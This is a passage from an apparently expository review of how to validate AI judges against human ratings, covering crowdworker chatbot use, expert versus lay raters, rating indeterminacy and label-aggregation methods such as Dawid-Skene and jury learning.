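Estimates cover nearly this whole range. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, puts reported use of language models at close to a third for text-heavy crowd work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of participants used one even though researchers had asked them not to.

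Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence, the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched these histories to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for about 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it for a study at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Even this group used it on only about 6% of their submissions, according to the published figures. The rate did not rise detectably over the three years.

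The true rate on Prolific could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not observe, or lower, because people who use ChatGPT weekly are probably more likely than others to use it for a study. The average also covers many kinds of task. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT for longer and better-paid studies, so a demanding comparison of long chatbot answers could have a rate well above 1%.

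Researchers rarely catch workers using AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other fixed-format answers, but Prolific's detector checks only open-ended ones. Workers were paid for 99.6% of their assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly prohibiting AI.

The platform makes a large difference. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. On Prolific, 8% of 50 participants admitted to using AI or copied and pasted in ways that suggested it, compared with 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been independent participants.

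The samples are small and the method can misclassify people, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The flagged participants also answered six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions differently. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether a chatbot chose those answers or the participants clicked carelessly. Either would damage a set of ratings, but careless clicking would lower a judge's measured agreement, while chatbot answers would raise it.

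Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Reply to Westwood* that fully automated respondents are a separate problem from participants who consult a chatbot. An AI agent can complete a survey with no person taking part. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures, with 6% to 41% of participants failing its tests on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

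The two studies used different tests and platforms, and an inattentive person may fail a test meant to catch an AI. Andrew Gordon, who led the study with the lower figures and is an author of *Reply to Westwood*, has a conflict of interest because he works for Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a trial in which his team's main test flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people.

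Gordon's team also found that human responses were much better on platforms that recruit and manage their own panels than on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' respondents. This difference was several times larger than the effect of AI agents or AI assistance, so on most platforms careless people may be a bigger threat to the labels than chatbots. MTurk is the exception, and high agreement with ratings collected there since chatbots became popular is weak evidence that a judge agrees with people.

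## What experts and laypeople each measure

Researchers who distrust crowdworkers often pay experts instead. Whether that is worth the money depends on why the two groups' ratings differ. Experts may judge the same quality as laypeople but with less random error, in which case a larger group of laypeople could replace them. Or they may judge a different quality, and then adding more laypeople would not reproduce the experts' labels.

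### Telling noise from a different standard

Suppose laypeople and experts rate the same items, and researchers pool each group's ratings. Let ρ_L and ρ_E be the reliabilities of the two pooled labels, and let r be the correlation between the average opinion of all such laypeople and that of all such experts. Random error lowers the correlation between the labels just as it does for a judge:

observed correlation = r√(ρ_L ρ_E)

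As researchers add raters to both groups, the observed correlation between the lay and expert averages approaches r, which is 1 if both groups judge the same quality and lower if they judge different ones. The best test is to collect many lay ratings and several expert ratings of each item and see whether the lay average converges on the expert one. With fewer ratings, researchers can estimate r by dividing the observed correlation by √(ρ_L ρ_E), where ρ_L and ρ_E are the reliabilities of the lay and expert averages, though the estimate is rough when reliability is low.

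Suppose one layperson's ratings have a reliability of 0.2 and one expert's 0.5. Pooling five laypeople gives 0.56 and pooling three experts gives 0.75. If r, the correlation between the two groups' judgments without rating noise, is 1, the two pooled labels should correlate at about 0.65. Four laypeople would then be as reliable as one expert, and a team should hire whichever is cheaper. If the observed correlation were 0.3 instead, r would be about 0.46, and the average rating of even an unlimited crowd would correlate with expert opinion only at that level.

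A low r doesn't show which group is right. It shows only that the choice between them matters.

### Experts and crowdworkers on SummEval

SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts in summarization and five crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports Krippendorff's alpha within and between the two groups. Alpha among the experts was highest for factual consistency, at 0.798. It was about 0.5 on every criterion among the crowdworkers, and at most 0.247 between the groups.

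That maximum was for relevance, where agreement among the experts themselves was only 0.398. If alpha behaves like a correlation and both groups judged the same quality, agreement between experts and crowdworkers should have been about 0.45. So noise doesn't explain the gap even for relevance, where the two groups were closest.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared pooled labels. They used the median of the three experts as the standard and scored the crowd's median and two AI judges against it:

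| | One expert with the other two | Crowd median with expert median | Gemma 3 with expert median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.39 | −0.38 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

On consistency, Gemma 3 agrees with the experts almost as well as an individual expert does, though the three-person median it is compared with is a slightly easier target. Its agreement with the crowd median on the same criterion is about −0.32. A team would probably accept this judge if it used the experts for validation, but would reject it if it used the crowdworkers.

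Alpha also falls when two groups use different parts of the scale, so the negative values don't necessarily mean that the crowd preferred the summaries that experts disliked. Suppose an expert gives 90% of summaries a 5 and the rest a 4, and a crowdworker scores every summary exactly one point lower. They rank the summaries identically, yet alpha for evenly spaced scores is −0.47. Similarly, the experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of summaries and Gemma 3 usually scored lower, so its alpha was negative even though its ranking correlated weakly but positively with theirs (Kendall's tau of 0.25). The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, so part of its −0.35 on consistency probably has the same cause. A rank correlation between the crowd and the experts would show how much.

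The result for coherence is harder to explain this way, because the experts gave a median of 4 or 5 to only about half the summaries. SummEval also found that the crowdworkers' scores on all four criteria were highly correlated, which suggests that they were scoring one overall impression rather than separating the criteria. Adding workers would make that impression more stable but would not make it a measure of coherence.

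In their first round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did (0.41 compared with 0.49). Their agreement rose to 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their ratings. The expert labels may therefore differ from the crowd labels partly because the crowdworkers never got a second round. Checking a short summary against a news article requires care more than specialist knowledge, and crowdworkers with better pay and a chance to revise might have come closer to the experts' ratings.

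### Harm that users may not notice

In emotional support, experts are supposed to notice things that users miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers scored the replies for soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame).

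Two trained raters recruited from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies. Chi and colleagues also recruited 94 American adults on Prolific, and about three of them rated each reply. Both trained raters marked endorsing behaviour as present in 30 instances, and the majority of lay raters agreed in 18 of them (60%). When both trained raters marked a behaviour as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

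The published agreement figures make it possible to test whether laypeople used a different standard. The "expected" column shows how well the lay mean should agree with the trained raters' mean if both groups judged the same behaviour and differed only in noise. It treats the coefficients as correlations:

| | Trained rater with trained rater | Layperson with layperson | Lay mean with trained mean: expected | Lay mean with trained mean: observed |
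|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

For soothing and reframing, laypeople and trained raters agreed less than noise alone predicts, so they may have understood these behaviours somewhat differently. For endorsing, which laypeople supposedly cannot see, both groups were inconsistent, laypeople extremely so, but they agreed with each other about as much as we would expect if they were looking for the same thing. With only two trained raters and 60 replies, all these figures are rough.

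More lay ratings would help settle the matter. If every instance of endorsing were equally easy to spot, and a majority of three laypeople caught 60% of them, then each layperson would catch about 57% alone, and a majority of 25 would catch about 75%. But if some instances are obvious and nearly everyone misses the others, a larger panel would miss the same ones.

Laypeople rated the friend and therapist personas almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the friend persona endorsed more and reframed less. A judge that predicted these ratings perfectly would still be useless for detecting endorsement, so Chi and colleagues treat user ratings and checks for specific behaviours as separate measurements. They did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they note that agreeing with a user who was treated unfairly can be appropriate.

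### When experts disagree with one another

Experts don't all apply the same standard. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four AI models respond. A good response would notice that information was missing, ask for it or express uncertainty. Three physicians, one of them Afrasyab, judged a sample of 50 responses without knowing which model had written them. They called 52%, 54% and 70% of them appropriate.

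Afrasyab gave the 54% figure, so the other two are the independent ones. These two clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 responses, with a κ of 0.47. Four AI judges rated the same responses, and how lenient they look depends on which clinician is the standard:

| Judge | Called appropriate | Compared with the stricter clinician | Compared with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
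| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

A team that hired only the stricter clinician would conclude that all four judges are too lenient. Compared with the other clinician, only GPT-5.5 is clearly more lenient. Taking the majority verdict of the three physicians doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Afrasyab and the stricter clinician agreed on 47 of the 50 responses, so the third physician could decide the majority on only three.

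Some of the disagreement may come from the test items. Afrasyab checked the 33 shortened conversations behind the sample and found that 14 could still be answered and 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help, where expressing uncertainty is often irrelevant. But the gap between the judges and the physicians' majority was larger on the clinical questions that had lost essential information.

Law examiners can disagree even more. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council grade the same 15 exam answers from 0 to 10. The examiners and three AI judges all had the official grading rules and a model answer. Agreement (alpha) was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the AI judges.

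Nearly all of the difference came from one of the three questions. Several candidates reached the right conclusion on it without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. One examiner gave three such answers scores of 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8 and the AI judges gave them between 5.5 and 7. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups.

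The AI judges' higher agreement therefore does not show greater legal skill. They noticed the same omission as the examiners, and all treated it leniently. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 26 AI judges in total, and none consistently scored these answers as the strict examiner did. A team that picks the judge that agrees best with the whole panel will tend to get one that shares the majority's reading, even though the strict reading is also compatible with the rules. With only 15 answers, the overall figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

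Experts also agree more on some qualities than on others. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of 200 supportive conversations by three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three AI models on 21 aspects of empathy. Weighted κ, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 between experts. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 between the experts' median rating and Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

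Experts agreed most on behaviour that is visible in the text, such as giving practical advice (0.77) or asking about the other person's experiences (0.76). They agreed much less about whether a reply conveyed an understanding of those experiences (0.29). The judge tended to do well on the same aspects as the experts, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of κ values. For crowdworkers the correlation was only 0.17, so they often diverged from the experts even on aspects where the experts agreed with each other. This is some evidence that crowdworkers applied a different standard, though their own consistency may also have varied across aspects.

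Experts' stated criteria may not fully capture how they rate. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small Llama model could reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. Without any information about the expert, the model matched 34% of one person's scores but 2% of another's. The researchers then edited the model directly to supply each expert's professional background, with or without the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgment is partly tacit, but also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalizing. A larger model might also have made better use of the descriptions.

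### Local knowledge

An expert in one country may lack knowledge that matters in another. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how five AI judges and Rwandan clinicians rated answers to 524 sampled questions from community health workers. The answers came from five language models and other local clinicians. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, possible harm, demographic bias and understanding of local conditions.

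The six raters came from Butaro District Hospital, which worked with the national health agency to choose them to represent frontline medical judgment in Rwanda. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which describes the original data collection, calls them senior doctors. Four had three years of clinical experience, one had four and one had five. They were experts in Rwandan frontline care more than in any medical specialty, which suits the questions they judged.

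Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than a point apart in a meeting led by a third clinician. The researchers dropped the few cases that remained unresolved. The reference scores are therefore closer to a negotiated consensus than to independent opinions, so formulas that assume independent errors don't apply to them.

Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge, met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, and the others met it on three at most. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight. Even meeting the standard is limited evidence of agreement, because a judge can match the clinicians' average score while disagreeing with them about which answers are good.

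The judges failed most clearly on demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score when the clinicians found some answers biased. Williams and colleagues attribute the differences between judges and clinicians mainly to contextual clinical knowledge missing from the rubric. This is plausible, and three of the five judges' scores were clearly further from the clinicians' when the text was in Kinyarwanda instead of English. But the judges did not fail in the same way on understanding of local conditions, where local knowledge should matter most. The study also had no clinicians from outside Rwanda. If foreign doctors had rated the same answers and missed the same bias, that would be much stronger evidence that a lack of local knowledge explains the judges' failure.

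Local experts also have preferences. The clinicians' odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as large when another clinician had written the answer. The human answers may have been better suited to Rwandan practice, or the raters may have favoured a familiar style. Either way, a judge that didn't share this preference would agree less with the clinicians.

### How large benchmarks use experts

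HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, drew on 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote separate criteria for each conversation, such as a requirement that the answer state a particular dose, and a judge decides only whether the answer meets each one. Williams and colleagues report that HealthBench's developers tested GPT-4.1 on 34 criteria and found that it matched physicians on all of them.

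That result is compatible with the one from Rwanda. A judge needs little medical knowledge to check an answer against a physician's list of what it must contain, but it has to rely on its own knowledge when the rubric has only a general criterion, such as whether the answer could cause harm. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings but large differences by task, rubric and model. With the HealthBench approach, the choice of experts matters earlier, when the criteria are written, because a judge can match physicians perfectly on criteria that omit something a Rwandan clinician would consider essential.

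GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations. The people recruited for it had an average of 14 years' experience. Graders from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. So even an experienced professional's preference is a noisy label for one piece of work, though the noise largely averages out over hundreds of tasks. The 71% figure doesn't show whether graders disagreed about the substance of the work or about taste, such as formatting.

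### Choosing between experts, users and communities

Experts are the right raters when a response can be wrong or harmful in ways its reader is unlikely to notice. For example, a patient may find an answer clear and helpful even though it gives the wrong dose. The experts should know the setting in which people will use the answer. A study should also use more than one expert, since a single clinician's strictness can decide whether an AI judge passes validation.

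Users are the right people to rate their own satisfaction and whether an explanation makes sense to them. The best rater is often the person who asked the question. Chi and colleagues' lay participants read replies to strangers' posts, so their helpfulness ratings may differ from the posters' own.

When an AI judge enforces a community's norms, such as what counts as an insult in an online forum, the raters should come from that community. A linguist may know more about a word's history, but the label is supposed to record how members react to it. Demographic groups within the community may disagree, so the sample has to represent them too.

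Many applications need ratings from more than one of these pools, and those ratings should be kept separate. Suppose clinicians rate a reply 1 out of 5 for safety and users rate it 5 for helpfulness. The average of 3 describes neither group's opinion, and a judge that learns to predict it weights safety and helpfulness equally, even though nobody chose that weighting.

### Labels that anyone can check

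Some tasks can be labeled without asking raters what they prefer. A program can be run against its tests, and a multiple-choice answer can be checked against the key. These labels don't depend on who was available to rate, and a judge that corrects a common human mistake gets credit for it. They also reveal which judges have learned what people like instead of what is true, such as the Llama model that did well on MT-Bench but badly on JudgeBench.

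A task whose answer is nearly checkable also needs fewer experts. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a single clinician evaluated the judges used for tasks such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list. Each judge scored at least 0.97 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A second clinician would read the list almost the same way. The study used another judge to decide whether a clinician's argument had caused a model to change its diagnosis. A second opinion would have been more useful for that task because it takes more interpretation.

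Many important qualities have no answer key. In Afrasyab's study, four models answered between 92% and 96% of ordinary multiple-choice medical questions correctly. In open-ended conversations with missing information, they gave overconfident answers 6% to 28% of the time according to GPT-5.5, which was probably a lenient judge. Validating a judge only on the multiple-choice questions would not show whether it can recognize such overconfidence.

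A checkable label can also be wrong. Afrasyab removed the patient descriptions from questions in MedMCQA, another medical exam dataset, and counted "not enough information" as the only correct response. The models gave some other answer 86% to 92% of the time. Many of the questions were short enough to answer without the description, so the models may often have been marked wrong for correct answers, and these figures may overstate their overconfidence.

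Even a correct answer key may settle only part of a grade. The three Thai examiners had written the model answers, and they all agreed that the candidates had reached the right conclusion on the disputed question. Yet one examiner gave a candidate's answer to that question a 1 and another gave it an 8, because the key did not determine how good the reasoning was.

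## When more than one rating is right

The Thai examiners' scores of 1 and 8 for the same answer are an example of rating indeterminacy, in which more than one rating of an item is correct under a reasonable reading of the instructions. A pooled label reduces the ratings to one, so a judge that gives a different but equally reasonable rating counts as wrong.

Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the term "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the raters' views can't all be right. But some raters do make mistakes, so a team has to find out which differences are mistakes before deciding how to handle them.

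### Slips, ambiguous instructions and differences of values

Suppose two people rate whether a chatbot's reply is rude, and only one says yes. One of them may have clicked the wrong button. The instructions may not say whether friendly teasing counts as rude. Or both may understand the question but have different ideas of good manners. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) points out that a low agreement coefficient is compatible with all of these explanations.

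| Cause | If the same person rates again | If the instructions become clearer | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rating often changes | Little effect | Pool more ratings, or retrain careless raters |
| Ambiguous instruction | The rating may change or stay the same | Disagreement shrinks | Rewrite the instruction, or accept several ratings |
| Difference of values | The rating usually stays the same | Disagreement remains | Decide whose values the label should represent |

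Retraining or removing a rater who has different values only hides the disagreement. Yet *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that managers of rating projects often treat all low agreement as error. It also describes items that lack the information needed to rate them. Clearer instructions can't supply that information, but a "can't tell" option would at least record that it's missing.

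Repeat ratings show how much of the disagreement comes from people's own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

To see what this implies, suppose a person has a settled preference but picks the other response with probability s each time. The two choices then match with probability

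(1 − s)² + s²

This equals 0.68 when s is 0.2. Two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time, and a judge that always predicted a person's settled preference correctly would match a single choice 80% of the time. These figures are rough because the sample is small and the calculation ignores the "about the same" option. Some participants may also have changed their minds.

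For numerical ratings, we can estimate how similar raters' settled views are by dividing the correlation between different raters by a rater's correlation with their own earlier ratings. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), raters' scores correlated at about 0.67 with one another and at 0.79 with their own scores from five months earlier. If we treat these rank correlations as ordinary ones, dividing 0.67 by 0.79 gives a correlation of about 0.85 between the raters' settled views, which means that much of their apparent disagreement came from inconsistency in each rater's own scores.

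Raters can agree more with each other than with their own earlier ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rated the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. The texts apparently included a group selected for first scores that were far apart, and such a group contains many rating mistakes. The raters may also have come to understand the scale more similarly between the two rounds. Either way, most of the original disagreement did not reflect a lasting difference in values.

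Repeat ratings alone can't show whether people disagree because an instruction is ambiguous or because their values differ, since each person may read the instruction the same way every time. A better test is to clarify the instruction and see whether the disagreement shrinks. Researchers can also reduce careless mistakes and examine the disagreement that remains. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), raters worked through 40 items in two sets of 20, had no time limit, and were encouraged to take breaks. They then reported how clear the boundaries between neighbouring categories had felt.

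When raters choose different labels, their explanations can also show whether they read the text differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) analyses the explanations people gave when judging whether one statement follows from another. Raters whose explanations fell into the same category of reasoning mostly chose the same label. However, people may also invent reasons after the fact.

### Asking for every reasonable rating

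Most validations use forced-choice ratings, in which a rater must pick one option even if two seem right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every option they find reasonable. *MAFALDA* (2023), a benchmark of logical fallacies, had already allowed several labels to be correct for the same passage.

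Suppose the options are "toxic" and "not toxic". Let a be the share of raters who find only "toxic" reasonable, c the share who find both options reasonable, and f the probability that someone in this undecided group picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Then

share who pick "toxic" = a + f × c

share who find "toxic" reasonable = a + c

With more options, Guerdan and colleagues use matrices. The vector θ lists the share of raters with each possible response set, which is the set of options a rater finds reasonable. The forced-choice shares are O = Fθ, where F contains the probability that a rater with a given set picks each option. The shares of raters who find each option reasonable are Ω = Λθ, where Λ records which options belong to which set.

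Forced-choice ratings show only O. If 20% of raters pick "toxic", perhaps nobody else finds that label reasonable. Or perhaps another 40% find both labels reasonable but always pick "not toxic", in which case 60% could accept "toxic". An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that, even without slips, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified. A team can fully specify the task by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

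### How the agreement measure selects the judge

A team also has to decide how to summarize the ratings of each item. If raters must pick one option, the team can keep only the most common choice or keep the share of raters who picked each option. If raters can mark every option they find reasonable, the team can record the share who marked each one, or turn those shares into a list of acceptable options, such as every option that at least half the raters marked.

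These summaries call for different measures of agreement. The hit rate is the share of items on which the judge's most common choice matches the raters'. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the forced-choice shares of the raters, h, with those of the judge, j:

KL = Σ hₖ ln(hₖ / jₖ)

For response sets, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the share of raters and the share of judge runs that accept each option. It is zero when the two shares are the same for every option.

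The following example shows how the choice can reverse a ranking. Raters and two judges assess the same comment, with each judge answering many times:

| | Raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Both are reasonable | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Picks "toxic" when forced to choose | 20% | 20% | 60% |
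| Accepts "toxic" as reasonable | 60% | 20% | 60% |

When undecided, the raters always pick "not toxic" and judge B always picks "toxic". On forced choices, judge A looks perfect, with a hit rate of 1 and a KL divergence of 0, while judge B has a hit rate of 0 and a divergence of 0.33. But judge B rates each option reasonable exactly as often as the raters do, so its squared error is 0, compared with (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 for judge A.

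Which judge is better depends on how the platform will use the verdicts. If it hides comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, it should use judge B, because judge A would let this comment through. If it acts on what most people choose when they have to decide, it should use judge A.

Two measures of agreement on the same choices can also give different impressions of a judge. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and AI judges compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Human raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol matched a human verdict 64% of the time. If a tie counts as compatible with either preference, both figures rise to 90%. The judge's 20-point lead when verdicts must match exactly therefore comes from how people and judges use ties rather than from opposite preferences.

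### Experiments on eleven rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested these ideas on 11 rating tasks, including judging toxicity, the quality of summaries and whether one statement follows from another. The judges were nine commercial language models. For each agreement measure, they picked the judge that did best, then checked how well it performed in use. Judges selected through standard validation with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

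The paper's earlier version, which covers eight models, describes the procedure in more detail. The researchers drew about 200 items per task and ran every judge ten times per item with each kind of instruction. They evaluated the judges on two practical jobs. One was content filtering, where a judge should allow or block the same outputs as people would. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are toxic.

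The existing datasets contained only forced choices by humans, so the researchers simulated people's response sets. They used a parameter β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also accept the positive one:

share who accept the positive option = share who pick it + β × share who pick the negative option

In the toxicity example, half of the raters who picked "not toxic" also found "toxic" reasonable, so β is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. For the judges, the researchers could estimate β from the two sets of answers. It varied widely, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries.

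The researchers then varied β for the simulated people over the range they had found for the judges. Using measures based on the most common label led to worse choices of judge even when β was small. The best measure based on forced-choice shares worked about as well as the squared error until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3, and then did worse. On fluency, one version of KL divergence ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate.

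The size of the benefit from response sets is uncertain because nobody knows the true β for human raters. Two features of the design also favour response sets. Guerdan and colleagues defined good performance by the share of people who find a label reasonable, which is the quantity the squared error compares. A platform that wants to know what people choose when they have to decide might see no benefit. For the toxicity task, they chose comments on which raters often disagreed, so ordinary comments would probably show a smaller effect.

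The method's difficulty depends on the scale. Selecting all reasonable options may be easier than choosing between "yes" and "no", but a five-point scale has 31 possible response sets. The researchers reduced the summary ratings to two categories partly for this reason. If a team already has forced-choice ratings, it can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset and use them to estimate β. In the experiments, 100 to 200 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing β exactly.

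Clarifying the task may be the cheapest improvement. In a separate simulation with 50 artificial judges, one rating per item on a fully specified task led to choices as good as those from three ratings per item on an underspecified one. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend KL divergence. However, its value depends on which distribution comes first in the formula, and their main text and an appendix caption differ on which order works better.

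### Six labels from one set of votes

Many teams need one label per item even when people disagree. Suppose nine people rate a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. Four give it a 0 and three give it a 2. The other two, who belong to the religious group the comment mocks, give it a 4. A senior moderator who reads the comment and the platform's policy gives it a 3.

| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Most common rating | 0 |
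| Average | 1.6 |
| Raters weighted by estimated accuracy | 2 |
| Jury with half its seats for the mocked group | 2.4 |
| Senior moderator decides | 3 |
| Full distribution | 0 (44%), 2 (33%), 4 (22%) |

If the platform removes comments that score above 2, it would remove this one under the jury's or the senior moderator's score and keep it under the first three rules. The full distribution doesn't determine which it should do.

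Using the most common rating as the reference label is easy to explain and treats all raters equally. But it ignores every other rating, and a slightly different panel could reverse a close result. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for judges of serial drama, uses a stricter rule. Five people compare each pair of texts, and a pair gets a reference label only if a supermajority agrees. It records the other pairs as disagreements.

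A senior rater can settle disagreements caused by mistakes well, because that person can check the facts and the instructions. When raters disagree about values, the label becomes the senior rater's opinion, and the final dataset would not show that five of the nine people saw some toxicity and four saw none.

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights raters by their estimated accuracy. It starts with provisional labels, such as each item's majority vote, and estimates how often each rater gives each rating when a given label is correct. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each label is correct, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

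The 2 in the table is the result if the method has estimated from other comments that the four people who gave a 0 are right 50% of the time and the other five 80% of the time. This also assumes that all five ratings are equally likely in advance and that mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong ratings. Each person who is right 50% of the time then multiplies the relative weight of the rating they gave by 0.5/0.125 = 4, and each person who is right 80% of the time multiplies it by 0.8/0.05 = 16. The weights are 4⁴ = 256 for a 0, 16³ = 4,096 for a 2, and 16² = 256 for a 4. Ratings that nobody gave have a weight of 1 each, so the probability of a 2 is 89%.

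This is a good way to reduce the influence of careless raters, but like Bonagiri and colleagues' method, it assumes that every item has one correct label. If a minority group consistently sees insults that others miss, the method will usually estimate that the group's members are inaccurate and give their ratings less weight. The new labels then move closer to the majority's view, which can make the minority look even less accurate in the next round.

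Keeping the full distribution avoids this problem and lets researchers choose a rule later. But an accurate distribution needs many raters per item, and the shares alone don't show who disagreed. In the example, they wouldn't show that both people who gave a 4 belonged to the group the comment mocked.

### Choosing the jury explicitly

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should decide openly whose ratings count. A developer using their system chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups, and the system predicts how that jury would rate a new comment.

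The researchers trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five of 17,280 people. It works in four steps:

1. A model predicts how each rater in the dataset would rate the new comment, using the text, the rater's demographic groups and the rater's own past ratings.
2. The system draws many juries that match the developer's specification.
3. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury.
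4. It reports the median of those averages, along with how much the juries' verdicts vary.

The developer can reserve jury seats based on the topic, for example by reserving more seats for women when a comment is about women. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

The jury model, which predicts each rater's judgment, was much more accurate than a standard classifier, which gives one prediction for everybody. On a scale from 0 to 4, the jury model missed individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters, so the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. For groups of ten raters, the jury model missed the average rating by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

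Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design 12-person juries for an imaginary platform. Compared with the original rater pool, which was 74% white, the 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-white members and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary members. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments.

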